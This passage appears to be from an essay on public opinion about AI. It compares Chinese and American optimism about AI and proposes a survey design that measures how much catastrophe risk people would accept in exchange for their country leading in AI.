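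Other evidence about Chinese opinion is thin. The magazine Asterisk cites a Stanford report in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. The magazine cautions that outsiders can have trouble telling optimism from fear in a country that lived through mass layoffs in the 1990s. OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025) reports that Chinese people disagree about their country's role in the world, but that survey was about foreign policy in general.

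Researchers could use Lundgren and Tallberg's method to measure the conflict directly. They could show people pairs of policies that differ in their own country's chance of leading in AI and the world's chance of a catastrophe, and see how much added risk of catastrophe people would accept for a better chance of leading. The answers would be rough, because people find small probabilities hard to compare, but governments would learn more about their mandate from them than from another question about whether AI needs rules.
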